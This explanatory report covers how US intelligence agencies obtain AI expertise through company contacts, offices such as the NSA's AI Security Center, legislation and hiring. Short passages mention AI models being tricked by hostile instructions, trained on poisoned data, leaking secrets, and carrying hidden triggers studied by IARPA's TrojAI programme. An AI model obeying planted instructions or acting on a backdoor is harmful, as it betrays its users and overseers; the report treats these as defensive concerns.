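# How US intelligence agencies keep up with AI: in-house expertise, contact with AI companies and warning of foreign advances

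## Why US intelligence agencies depend on private companies to understand AI

The United States intelligence community (IC) is the group of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse information about foreign powers and threats to national security. These organisations have to work out what other countries can do with artificial intelligence (AI), and they have to understand the technology well enough to interpret what they find. Most of the technical knowledge they need is in private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, known as frontier developers because they build the most capable general AI models. The agencies therefore learn about the most advanced AI largely from outside, by hiring people, buying products, testing models that companies volunteer and talking to the people who build them.

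### The intelligence community

Two of the 18 organisations, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), belong to no department. Nine belong to the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) and seven to other departments, according to ODNI's *Members of the IC*. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, the CIA manages human sources, and the National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates spy satellites. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, also protects classified and military networks, which brings it into contact with AI companies over security. Analysis is spread across more agencies. The CIA has a directorate for it, the Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign militaries, the State Department has its own bureau, and the Energy Department's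 intelligence office can draw on scientists at the department's laboratories. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both a police force and an intelligence agency, and works mainly inside the country.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and sets priorities for all of them, but does not command most of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community Elements* (2018), Congress created the post in December 2004, in the same law that gave the FBI an intelligence directorate.

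US intelligence agencies mostly collect intelligence on foreign targets. The NSA can try to intercept the messages of an AI laboratory in Beijing, but it has far less freedom to do so with one in San Francisco. Most of what the agencies know about an American developer's work comes from what the developer publishes or agrees to tell them.

### Technological surprise

Intelligence agencies follow foreign science largely to avoid technological surprise, which happens when a rival gains or uses a technical capability that a government did not foresee or did not prepare for. The best-known case in American history was mostly a failure to prepare rather than a failure to foresee.

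On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik-1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The American press and public took it for an intelligence failure. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed the record and found that the government had known roughly what to expect. According to a formal estimate of December 1955, the Soviets would be able to orbit a simple satellite by 1958. According to another in March 1957, they could do so by the end of that year. President Eisenhower had what Ryan and Keeley call strategic warning, meaning knowledge that an event is on its way, but he lacked tactical warning, meaning the detailed schedule.

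Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, had also urged in September 1954 that the United States launch a satellite before the Soviet Union, for the prestige. The administration nonetheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which could not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that used an existing rocket and promised a launch a year sooner. Ryan and Keeley conclude that policymakers are responsible for how they respond to a warning. The CIA published their article in its own journal and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has also released 59 documents from the period that others can use to check it. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, is a better example of a failure to foresee an advance. It came earlier than Washington expected, partly because Soviet spies had stolen secrets from Los Alamos.

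Bissell had an advantage in 1954 that his successors lack. Military laboratories did all of America's rocket research, so the government already knew what American rockets could do. He could therefore write with some confidence that the two countries' ability to orbit a small satellite was "approximately the same".

### What the companies hold

Biden (2024) wrote in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. The recent shift in AI, he wrote, instead took place "mostly outside of Government" and relies on computing power and expertise that are largely in private hands.

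Private firms invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a programme that lends computing power and data to academics. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cite this figure in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, taking it from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The ratio exaggerates the gap between private and public spending because it leaves out everything else the government spends on AI, openly or in secret. But they also report that spending on non-defence AI research was about a tenth of the $32 billion a national commission had called for by the 2026 fiscal year.

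A government could in principle hire the people and buy the computers it needs, but getting access to companies' unreleased models is harder. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that companies may not disclose what these internal models can do, which leaves officials unsure how capable the most advanced AI is. They want the president to survey the leading developers every quarter under the Defense Production Act, which lets him question companies about the country's industrial capacity and keep the answers confidential.

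An outside investigation in 2026 showed how much an internal model can change an assessment of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, carried it out at Anthropic's invitation and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, results from unreleased models, and data on training and computing power. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

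The public version mainly compares the rate of AI progress before and after October 2025. METR used an Anthropic index that combines scores on many tests into one scale, and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

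Part of that estimate rests on models that nobody outside Anthropic could have tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR knew only as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. METR's figure was higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in an earlier company document because it counted newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi argues that the internal scores rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its pace. An analyst with only public data therefore risks getting the trend wrong, which is worse than recognizing it late.

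METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", in METR's words, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could still tell readers how much access it had and whether a finding depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that an account of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

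McCandlish's second reason is serious because foreign developers read these reports too. But it is a much stronger reason against publishing the evidence than against showing it to officials who can keep a secret. Thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

The company's own publications were not an adequate substitute for access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Even with access, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress, and it warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may overstate real improvement. In informal polls, company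 staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated that as very weak evidence. An intelligence agency with the same access would face the same problems of interpretation and would need people able to deal with them.

### Three kinds of knowledge

To understand AI, an agency might need to know at least three things: what models can do now, what developers expect next, and what rivals have. An agency can know a lot about one of these and almost nothing about another.

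The current capability of AI models is the easiest thing to establish. Anyone can test a released model, and developers can choose to let the government test unreleased ones, as Biden's 2024 memorandum already provided for. But test results quickly go out of date. In June 2026, President Trump gave officials 120 days to update the way they buy AI, and Anthropic finished training at least two new models before the deadline.

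Developers' expectations about future AI lie in their plans, forecasts and the hunches of senior researchers, and testing a finished model will not reveal them. METR's access included forecasts of how a future model would score. McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the pace of research because most of it happens inside the companies. For an agency, these expectations are the closest thing to strategic warning about AI, but they come from people with something to sell. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing while METR did its work. A developer may also have reasons to understate its progress, and the August risk report shows that a published account can understate it.

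Studying foreign rivals is the agencies' traditional work, and they have means of doing it that no company has, but they still need the companies' help. Suppose an analyst obtains a foreign laboratory's internal test results. How alarming they are depends on whether American models reached the same scores last month or two years ago. An analyst who has only the public American scores will think the foreign laboratory is closer to the lead than it is. Companies can also hold direct evidence about rivals. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, often requires sending the stronger model many questions, which its owner may notice.

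### The governing documents

Four documents frame the government's current approach.

- National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), 24 October 2024: President Biden told the national security agencies to adopt AI with safeguards, and made the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the government's main contact for developers on voluntary safety testing.
- The AI Action Plan, July 2025: the Trump White House issued a broad set of recommendations, among them, as ExecutiveGov notes, that the government's existing procedures for handling cyber incidents should cover AI.
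- Executive Order (EO) 14409, 2 June 2026: Trump set up a new voluntary government review of powerful models before their release.
- National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), 5 June 2026: Trump replaced NSM-25, ordered faster adoption of commercial AI, and told the DNI to give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the move from NSM-25 to NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, though it notes that the language on human accountability and civil liberties was kept. The government's point of contact for AI companies also changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) names the NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, as the office for security partnerships with these companies. It does not mention the Commerce Department,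 and the secretary of commerce is not among its recipients.

Trump also ordered "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" in NSPM-11, but the stated purpose is to get the best models to national security staff quickly. Using a model teaches an agency a lot about that model but less about what its developer has not yet released. In another clause, Trump calls for "closing the capability gap" between what the public can use and what the national security workforce can use, which Small Wars Journal calls a tacit admission that the agencies had fallen behind ordinary customers.

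Both memoranda provide for classified annexes, so the published texts contain only part of the instructions. The memoranda are orders with deadlines and conditions about funding, and they do not show whether anyone carried them out.

### "Super intelligence" and the renamed offices

Readers of recent federal documents will see AI called "Super Intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires executive agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said that morning, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*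 prints the order's text and describes its aim as improving the technology's image with a hostile public.

The order does not change any legal category, because it defines SI as whatever the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential documents. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, so readers could easily misunderstand a federal report that uses "SI" for an ordinary chatbot.

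Two offices that deal with AI companies changed their names. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The rest of this report uses the term "AI", as the statute and all four governing documents still do, and calls the two offices the AI Security Center and CAISI.

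## The offices inside the agencies that follow AI

Most of the AI offices that US intelligence agencies describe publicly either deploy models for the agency's own staff or secure models and the systems around them against theft and tampering. The work of studying AI is the hardest to find on an organisation chart. It involves finding out what the technology can do, where it is going and how far foreign laboratories have got, in order to guard against technological surprise.

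### Why running AI does not teach an agency to assess it

The NSA has given its staff a desktop AI tool called Ask Mary. It is supposedly named after the head of the division that brings AI into the agency's work, according to *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), the partisan site RedState's summary of a Washington Post report. A team that runs such a tool has to know how to get a model onto a classified network, which files the model may read, who may use it and how often it makes mistakes. These questions concern a finished product, so the team can do the job well without knowing how much computing power the developer used in training, where the data came from or which experiments failed.

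An analyst assessing a laboratory in Hangzhou might have to judge a model that does not exist yet from chip purchases, research papers, job advertisements and some intercepted messages. That requires knowing how people build large models and what usually goes wrong. Using AI every day helps a little, because it teaches people to distrust impressive test scores. But an agency that gives every employee an excellent chatbot may still have nobody who can tell whether a Chinese developer's claim about cheap training is plausible.

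Security work is close to studying AI, because protecting a model from theft requires knowing which parts of the model, or of the process that made it, a thief would most want.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the centre at the National Press Club in Washington in September 2023. It consolidated the NSA's existing AI security work, as Clark reported in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023). Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A model can learn the wrong thing if someone plants false material in its training data, do the wrong thing if someone tricks it with a hostile instruction, and reveal the wrong thing if it gives away secrets.

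The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors, other companies and federal agencies on cyber threats. The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists three tenets: to detect and counter AI vulnerabilities, to advance partnerships with industry and experts, and to develop and promote good security practice. It gives no staff numbers or budget. The NSA is thought to employ more than 30,000 people, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of the Washington Post's report. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) reports that the agency had cut its workforce by 2,000 people by December 2025.

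The centre combines information from companies and researchers with its distinctive input, the NSA's own intelligence on how foreign hackers work. Its public output is guidance for people who run AI systems, above all on classified and military networks and in the defence industry. In May 2026 it published advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data (NSA, *News & Highlights*). In October it joined CAISI and other agencies in advising organisations on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). This guidance would not help an official who wants to know how good China's models are. The centre may produce classified work that would help, but outsiders cannot check.

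Congress gave the centre a basis in law about a year after Nakasone's announcement, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the centre to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" and promote secure adoption of AI. Counter-artificial intelligence means techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning to manipulate it in order to subvert it. The NSA's director can add other functions. The director can also close the centre once three years have passed, in December 2027, but must send the intelligence committees a report on its effectiveness and priority at least six months before closing it.

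A year later Congress added a duty that brings the centre closer to studying AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states. To write it, the NSA must identify which elements of the supply chain or development process would help a rival make progress on advanced AI if the rival obtained them. That requires a view on what holds the rival back now. Stolen training methods, for example, matter less if the rival lacks chips than if it lacks know-how. So the centre needs an assessment of foreign AI, whether it writes one itself or gets it from analysts elsewhere.

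The centre's other work has more to do with deploying AI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, says the centre works with CAISI on evaluations. The centre also lends expertise to a joint effort by the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, on running commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. According to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*, the NSA's executive director, Darren Turner, put the centre and its parent at the forefront of the agency's work shortly before Trump signed EO 14409. Trump added the security partnerships to the centre's duties in NSPM-11.

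### The NSA's new AI mission centre

In September 2026 the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told the workforce that he would rebuild the agency around five mission centres, for China, AI, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he gave the agency 30 days to carry out the change and that a former official expected the centres to be fully working by January 2027. A former official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by Infobae, that each centre's head will effectively have the powers of an NSA deputy director. The change moves AI up from an office within a collaboration centre to one of the agency's five main divisions.

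The AI mission centre's role is much less clear. Rudd could use it to spread tools like Ask Mary, bring together the agency's security experts, follow foreign AI, or do some mixture of these. Rudd has also put AI and China in separate centres, and an analyst of Chinese AI could reasonably belong to either. Matishak's sources said the centres would replace the existing directorates, but the Post could not establish whether they would replace the old divisions or overlap with them.

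The AI Security Center may be at particular risk. Congress specified in the 2024 law that it should be inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and Matishak found it unclear what would happen to that center. But the AI Security Center was still issuing guidance in October, after Rudd's timetable had begun.

The NSA has a poor record with reorganisations. Current and former officials regard NSA21, begun about a decade ago to combine the agency's offensive and defensive sides, as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. A later plan, EVO25, came to nothing. One current and one former official told Matishak that Rudd and his deputy expect the speed of the new plan to "break things". Specialists have less time for AI while they are working out whom they report to, though Rudd may be right that a slow agency needs a shock. A former official told the Post that the NSA was begging people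 who had left, especially leaders, to come back.

### The CIA's directorates and mission centres

The CIA divides its staff among five directorates, for analysis, operations, science and technology, digital work and support. It says its mission centres combine those skills to work on particular problems. AI is relevant to all of these directorates and centres, and the agency has no single public counterpart to the NSA's AI Security Center.

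John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, described his changes to the agency in a speech on 30 June 2026, which the agency published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026). He had turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure. The new directorate is no longer responsible for offensive hacking or for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public material. The agency's hackers, in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, got their own mission centre in 2025, according to The Record. Ratcliffe also created an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of access for companies.

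The new directorate's job is thus to deploy AI and secure the CIA's own systems. The loss of open-source work matters for the study of AI because foreign researchers publish a great deal that someone needs to read. Ratcliffe did not say in the speech who had taken over that work.

The partnerships office takes in offers and ideas from industry, and it could eventually help the agency learn what developers are planning. There is little evidence yet of how well it works. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, says it has already engaged Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. In the speech, though, Ratcliffe said he had personally invited those companies' leaders to the CIA early in his tenure.

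The people at the CIA who study foreign AI are harder to locate within the agency. Shortly before Ratcliffe's speech, Horizon placed the CIA's AI work, both its own use of the technology and its analysis of technical trends, in the digital directorate, the science and technology directorate and several mission centres. The CIA may have closed one of these, the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which it set up under Biden. An unsigned web digest, *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), reports that the agency dissolved the centre and moved its functions elsewhere, but this is weak evidence, and Ratcliffe did not mention the centre in his speech. If the digest is right, the CIA closed its only mission centre with technology in its name while its director was ranking emerging technology alongside China as the top priority.

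Ratcliffe told his audience that it would not be misplaced to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The changes he described were about buying technology faster, running it better and fighting in cyberspace. He described none for judging what foreign AI can do, but the omission proves little because an intelligence chief has good reasons not to discuss that at a cloud-computing event.

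### ODNI and IARPA

ODNI is supposed to coordinate other intelligence agencies' AI work, but it has been shrinking. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced that she would cut its staff by more than 40%. Avril Haines, the DNI under Biden, had named a chief AI officer to oversee AI work across the IC, but the job had no basis in law, and by July 2026 it was unclear whether anyone was doing it, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

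The office's known products concern deployment and security. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported that in spring 2026 the office was writing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tasks. The office had also created a shared repository of security authorisations, the approvals that software needs before an agency may run it. Sharing them can save a lot of time if each agency would otherwise repeat the same security review. It was also working with the Pentagon on joint use of classified commercial cloud services.

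In studying AI, ODNI mainly directs other agencies, and since NSPM-11 the priorities it sets for them have included foreign AI. The National Intelligence Council, which answers to the DNI, writes assessments on behalf of the whole IC, using the agencies' analysts and evidence. An office can do this with a small staff, but some of its people need to know enough about AI to notice when two agencies' reports disagree for technical reasons.

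The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI, pays for research that the agencies may need in future. It is the IC's counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Universities and companies do most of the work under contract, producing methods, data and test results. IARPA's TrojAI programme paid teams to find ways of detecting hidden triggers planted in AI models. Such research helps an agency decide whether to trust a model of unknown origin, but it doesn't reveal what a particular Chinese laboratory plans to do.

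### The Defense Intelligence Agency

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces, so it is the natural agency to ask how a rival's military uses AI. Like the NSA, it is a combat support agency and answers to both the Pentagon and the DNI. When it discusses its AI work, it talks most about deploying AI. MARS, its best-known project of this kind, is meant to replace an old database of foreign military forces and facilities with one that machine learning helps to keep current. Collins also names DIA, the CIA and the NSA as agencies planning to use more AI.

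With MARS, an analyst might learn sooner that a Chinese unit has moved. But it takes someone who understands both the software and the weapon to answer a question about foreign AI, such as whether the unit's new drones can choose targets without a human operator.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Each year Congress considers an intelligence authorization act, which authorises the agencies' funding in a classified schedule and gives them new duties in public text. The House passed the fiscal 2026 act as part of the defence act, and the Senate followed on 17 December 2025, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). The act took effect the next day. It requires the AI Security Center to write guidance on preventing theft.

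Both chambers then began work on intelligence authorization bills for fiscal 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the full Senate with an explanatory report in August. Members introduced the House bill, H.R. 9624, on 9 July (U.S. Congress, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), and the House committee approved it on 20 July. Both chambers still have to pass the same text before this Congress ends in January 2027, or the bills will lapse.

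According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), its bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, significantly increase funding for access to frontier models, and "codify and expand" the role of the NSA's AI Security Center. Federal News Network found no further detail on the funding in the unclassified text. Congress already wrote the center into law in 2024, so the expansion probably matters more than the codification.

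The Senate bill's title on AI has eleven sections, which the committee explains in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Five set rules for the agencies' own use of AI, such as labelling AI output in lethal targeting, and three concern security. Two direct IARPA to research how the IC's use of AI could contribute to unintended escalation and what may happen when hostile AI systems interact with the IC's own. Only one calls for analysis of other countries. It would require the DNI to assess the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export. The committee wants these assessments to cover the recipient's export controls, its dealings with China and the consequences if the technology spread beyond the recipient.

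That provision would create steady demand for people who study AI, perhaps more than ODNI could meet. The committee's list of relevant exports includes advanced chips, the machines that make them, and model weights, which are the numerical parameters a model learns in training.

Another section, outside the AI title, could matter as much. It would permit the NSA's director to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security. The NSA mainly collects intelligence, and wider authority to evaluate it would strengthen the agency's claim to produce its own judgements on foreign AI.

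The Senate committee also wants the AI Security Center to run a three-year pilot for sharing threat information with frontier developers, and to offer outside researchers a test-bed for AI security work. Together with its existing duties, the centre would then be writing guidance, testing models, briefing companies, helping with classified deployment and hosting researchers, in an agency that has cut 2,000 jobs and is reorganising. The classified schedule may include money for all this. Without enough money, the centre will have to choose among these duties, and it would be hard to drop the guidance because the law requires it.

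### One central office or many

Companies have an interest in dealing with fewer offices. Ratcliffe admitted in his June speech that the CIA had not always coordinated its own approaches to individual companies very well. If all eighteen agencies have their own contacts, security reviews and questions, they could waste the time of the few people at a developer who know the answers. The agencies also compete for the same scarce experts. An agency's only specialist may have no colleague who can spot a mistake, but specialists in a shared office can check each other's work.

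The DNI does not command most of the agencies, so they can resist attempts to centralise. In spring 2026 Gabbard tried to bring In-Q-Tel, the venture capital firm that the CIA backs, under ODNI's management. The CIA and others resisted, warning that the move could disrupt the firm's independence, according to Defense One, which cited Politico. The change would have given ODNI a better view of new technology across the IC, but taken some control of the firm from the CIA, which had long relied on it.

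Congress is also divided. The House committee wants a new chief AI officer in ODNI. The Senate committee would abolish ODNI's office of chief data officer and the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, but it also assigns tasks to a chief AI officer as if the post were already filled.

The argument for keeping experts in separate agencies is stronger for analysis. In an October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes poorly suited to that purpose, the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and both were right. The dissent existed because a second agency employed its own technical experts. But it did not change the estimate's conclusion, so separate expertise does not guarantee a good result.

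Such disagreements are likely over AI. METR had unusually good access to one company but still had to give a wide range for how much progress had sped up, and analysts will have far less information about foreign laboratories. If a single office assessed them all, it could be wrong with no one else in government equipped to object. Contact with companies, software approvals and records of model tests are better suited to centralisation, because agencies gain little from handling them separately.

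The House proposal is more limited. According to Federal News Network, the chief AI officer would be the DNI's main adviser on AI and lead strategies for adopting it across the intelligence community. A forceful officer might also ask who in the 18 agencies can assess a foreign model, but adoption would still be the main task.

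## Hiring, borrowing and training people who understand AI

An intelligence agency can hire people who understand AI, permanently or for a couple of years, borrow them from other employers, pay contractors, or train its own staff. In section 5 of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, Trump told agencies to use their special hiring and pay authorities. He also gave officials until 3 October to start setting up a reserve of outside experts and to put an AI curriculum into effect. The section's title, "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", emphasizes using AI, though parts of the section could also help agencies study the technology.

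*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is a detailed public study of how these routes work. It examines whether the government could bring in outside AI security experts within days or weeks of a crisis, such as the theft of a leading developer's model or the discovery of a backdoor in software that helps run the power grid. LawAI's researchers interviewed current and former officials and specialists outside government, and searched public information on where the experts work. They then compared federal hiring authorities on points such as whom an agency can hire, how long hiring takes and who pays.

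LawAI concluded that the government has too few AI security experts and cannot get more quickly, because even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. Interviewees said that nobody in government keeps a full list of the experts who hold clearances. CAISI, which one interviewee called the government's leading group for assessing AI, had slightly more than 20 staff. LawAI relied on officials who were willing to talk, and it could not estimate how many such experts the NSA has. It was also studying emergencies, whereas judging foreign AI is steadier work, for which an analyst who stays only three weeks is of little use.

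### Permanent staff

The main intelligence agencies hire outside the competitive civil service, so they can skip some of the examining and ranking of candidates that other departments do. A manager still has to define the job, find candidates, judge them and make an offer conditional on a security clearance. LawAI's interviewees described federal hiring teams as often short of staff, and its study warns that these teams may know too little about AI to assess applicants. Standard filters favour advanced degrees and long résumés, but some good AI researchers have only a bachelor's degree.

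The National Security Act lets the heads of intelligence agencies raise pay for posts that require science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It also lets the NSA's director pay up to 100 named people as much as the vice president, if they have advanced skills and perform critical functions in the agency's cyber mission. The NSA provision should cover someone who tests models for hacking ability, but it might not cover someone who uses chip purchases to work out what a laboratory in Hangzhou can train.

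Trump's instruction to use such authorities sets no deadline and creates no new authorities, so it will make a difference only where managers have left existing ones unused. LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries that compete with the private sector would be prohibitively expensive. That may be right for a crisis force, but a few dozen well-chosen people could do a lot to improve assessments of foreign AI.

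### Two-year tours

US Tech Force is the administration's programme for technologists who do not want a government career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service hiring policy, launched it in December 2025. It provides for 1,000 engineers and technical specialists to help the government use AI, according to *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune article. About 500 had started by mid-November 2026, Robles (2026) reports in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*.

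In June 2026 OPM and the Pentagon added a military track, War Force. Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026) describes a search for hundreds of young programmers to carry out the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their pay starts at $125,776, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* says applicants must be US citizens who can get a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and that recruits will work "down to the unit level". They will gain useful experience of how AI behaves in a large organisation, but few are likely to have helped train a frontier model.

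OPM is pushing the rest of the government in the same direction. In August it told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Recent graduates may know current methods better than veteran analysts, but they have had little time to see large projects fail.

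Keeping AI experts is another problem. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 for an AI Corps in 2024. By the time of LawAI's 2025 study, a number of them had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer.

### Pay and clearances against the pace of the companies

Top researchers at frontier developers can earn seven or even eight figures a year, according to LawAI, while federal pay ceilings are in six figures. In 2025, an agency could pay an outside expert or consultant it appointed at most about $163,000 a year.

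Clearance times are harder to establish because officials measure different parts of the process. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees clearance reform, publishes the most favorable figures in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. In early 2026 the government's main provider of background investigations took an average of 57 days for a Top Secret case and 44 for a Secret one, its best performance in more than a decade. But those averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. They also cover only the investigation, not the time the applicant spends supplying a lot of information beforehand or the time an official takes to decide the case afterward.

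The full process for a Top Secret clearance took 205 days across the government, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*. The trade site ClearanceJobs gives 243 days for employees of defence contractors, more than half of them spent waiting for the decision. Officials acknowledged in the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* that the full time "remains high", though it had started to improve. None of these figures is very reliable. Jones noticed that the council had changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. In 2024 GAO, Congress's auditor, found inaccurate and incomplete clearance statistics, and found that agencies did not measure some of the waiting time at the start of the process.

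Much intelligence work also requires access to "compartmented" information, which agencies restrict further. LawAI estimates that getting a Top Secret clearance with that access takes at least six months, and often closer to a year or more. Past drug use can rule an applicant out, and some agencies are far stricter about it than others.

An engineer who applied on 1 March 2026 and waited 243 days for a clearance would have received it on 30 October. In the last four months of that wait, Anthropic alone finished training at least three models. An engineer who stays at an AI developer while waiting keeps up with the field, so the agency is more likely to lose the candidate than to hire one whose knowledge is out of date.

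Specialists' knowledge goes out of date mostly after they join the government. At the pace of change METR found at Anthropic, a specialist who is eighteen months into a government tour and has no access to unreleased models may be describing how the companies used to work. A recruit who does unclassified work while waiting 243 days for a clearance would also spend a third of a two-year tour unable to read the relevant intelligence.

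### Borrowing people from other employers

In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress allowed intelligence agencies to exchange staff with private companies. ODNI used this authority to set up the IC Public-Private Talent Exchange. The moves are temporary, and companies keep paying the staff they lend, so the gap between government and private pay matters much less.

An agency might learn more by sending an analyst to an AI developer than by hosting one of the developer's engineers. In six months, the analyst could see how the company plans a model, which experiments it abandons and how much its researchers trust their own test scores. But the developer has good reasons to be careful about what it shows the analyst. Its foreign employees and customers might object to the visit, and it may not want the government to see how far along its next model is.

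LawAI compared three other ways of bringing in outsiders for a short time.

| Route | Who can come | Time to start | Who pays | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3–6 months, up to a year | Negotiable; the lending employer can pay everything | For-profit companies cannot take part |
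| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can slow it | The agency, up to the $163,000 limit, or the home employer if the expert waives federal pay | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| Schedule A appointment (a group of exceptions to normal hiring) | Depends on the category; usually anyone | Weeks or months | The agency, at ordinary federal rates | Some appointments cannot exceed 60 days a year |

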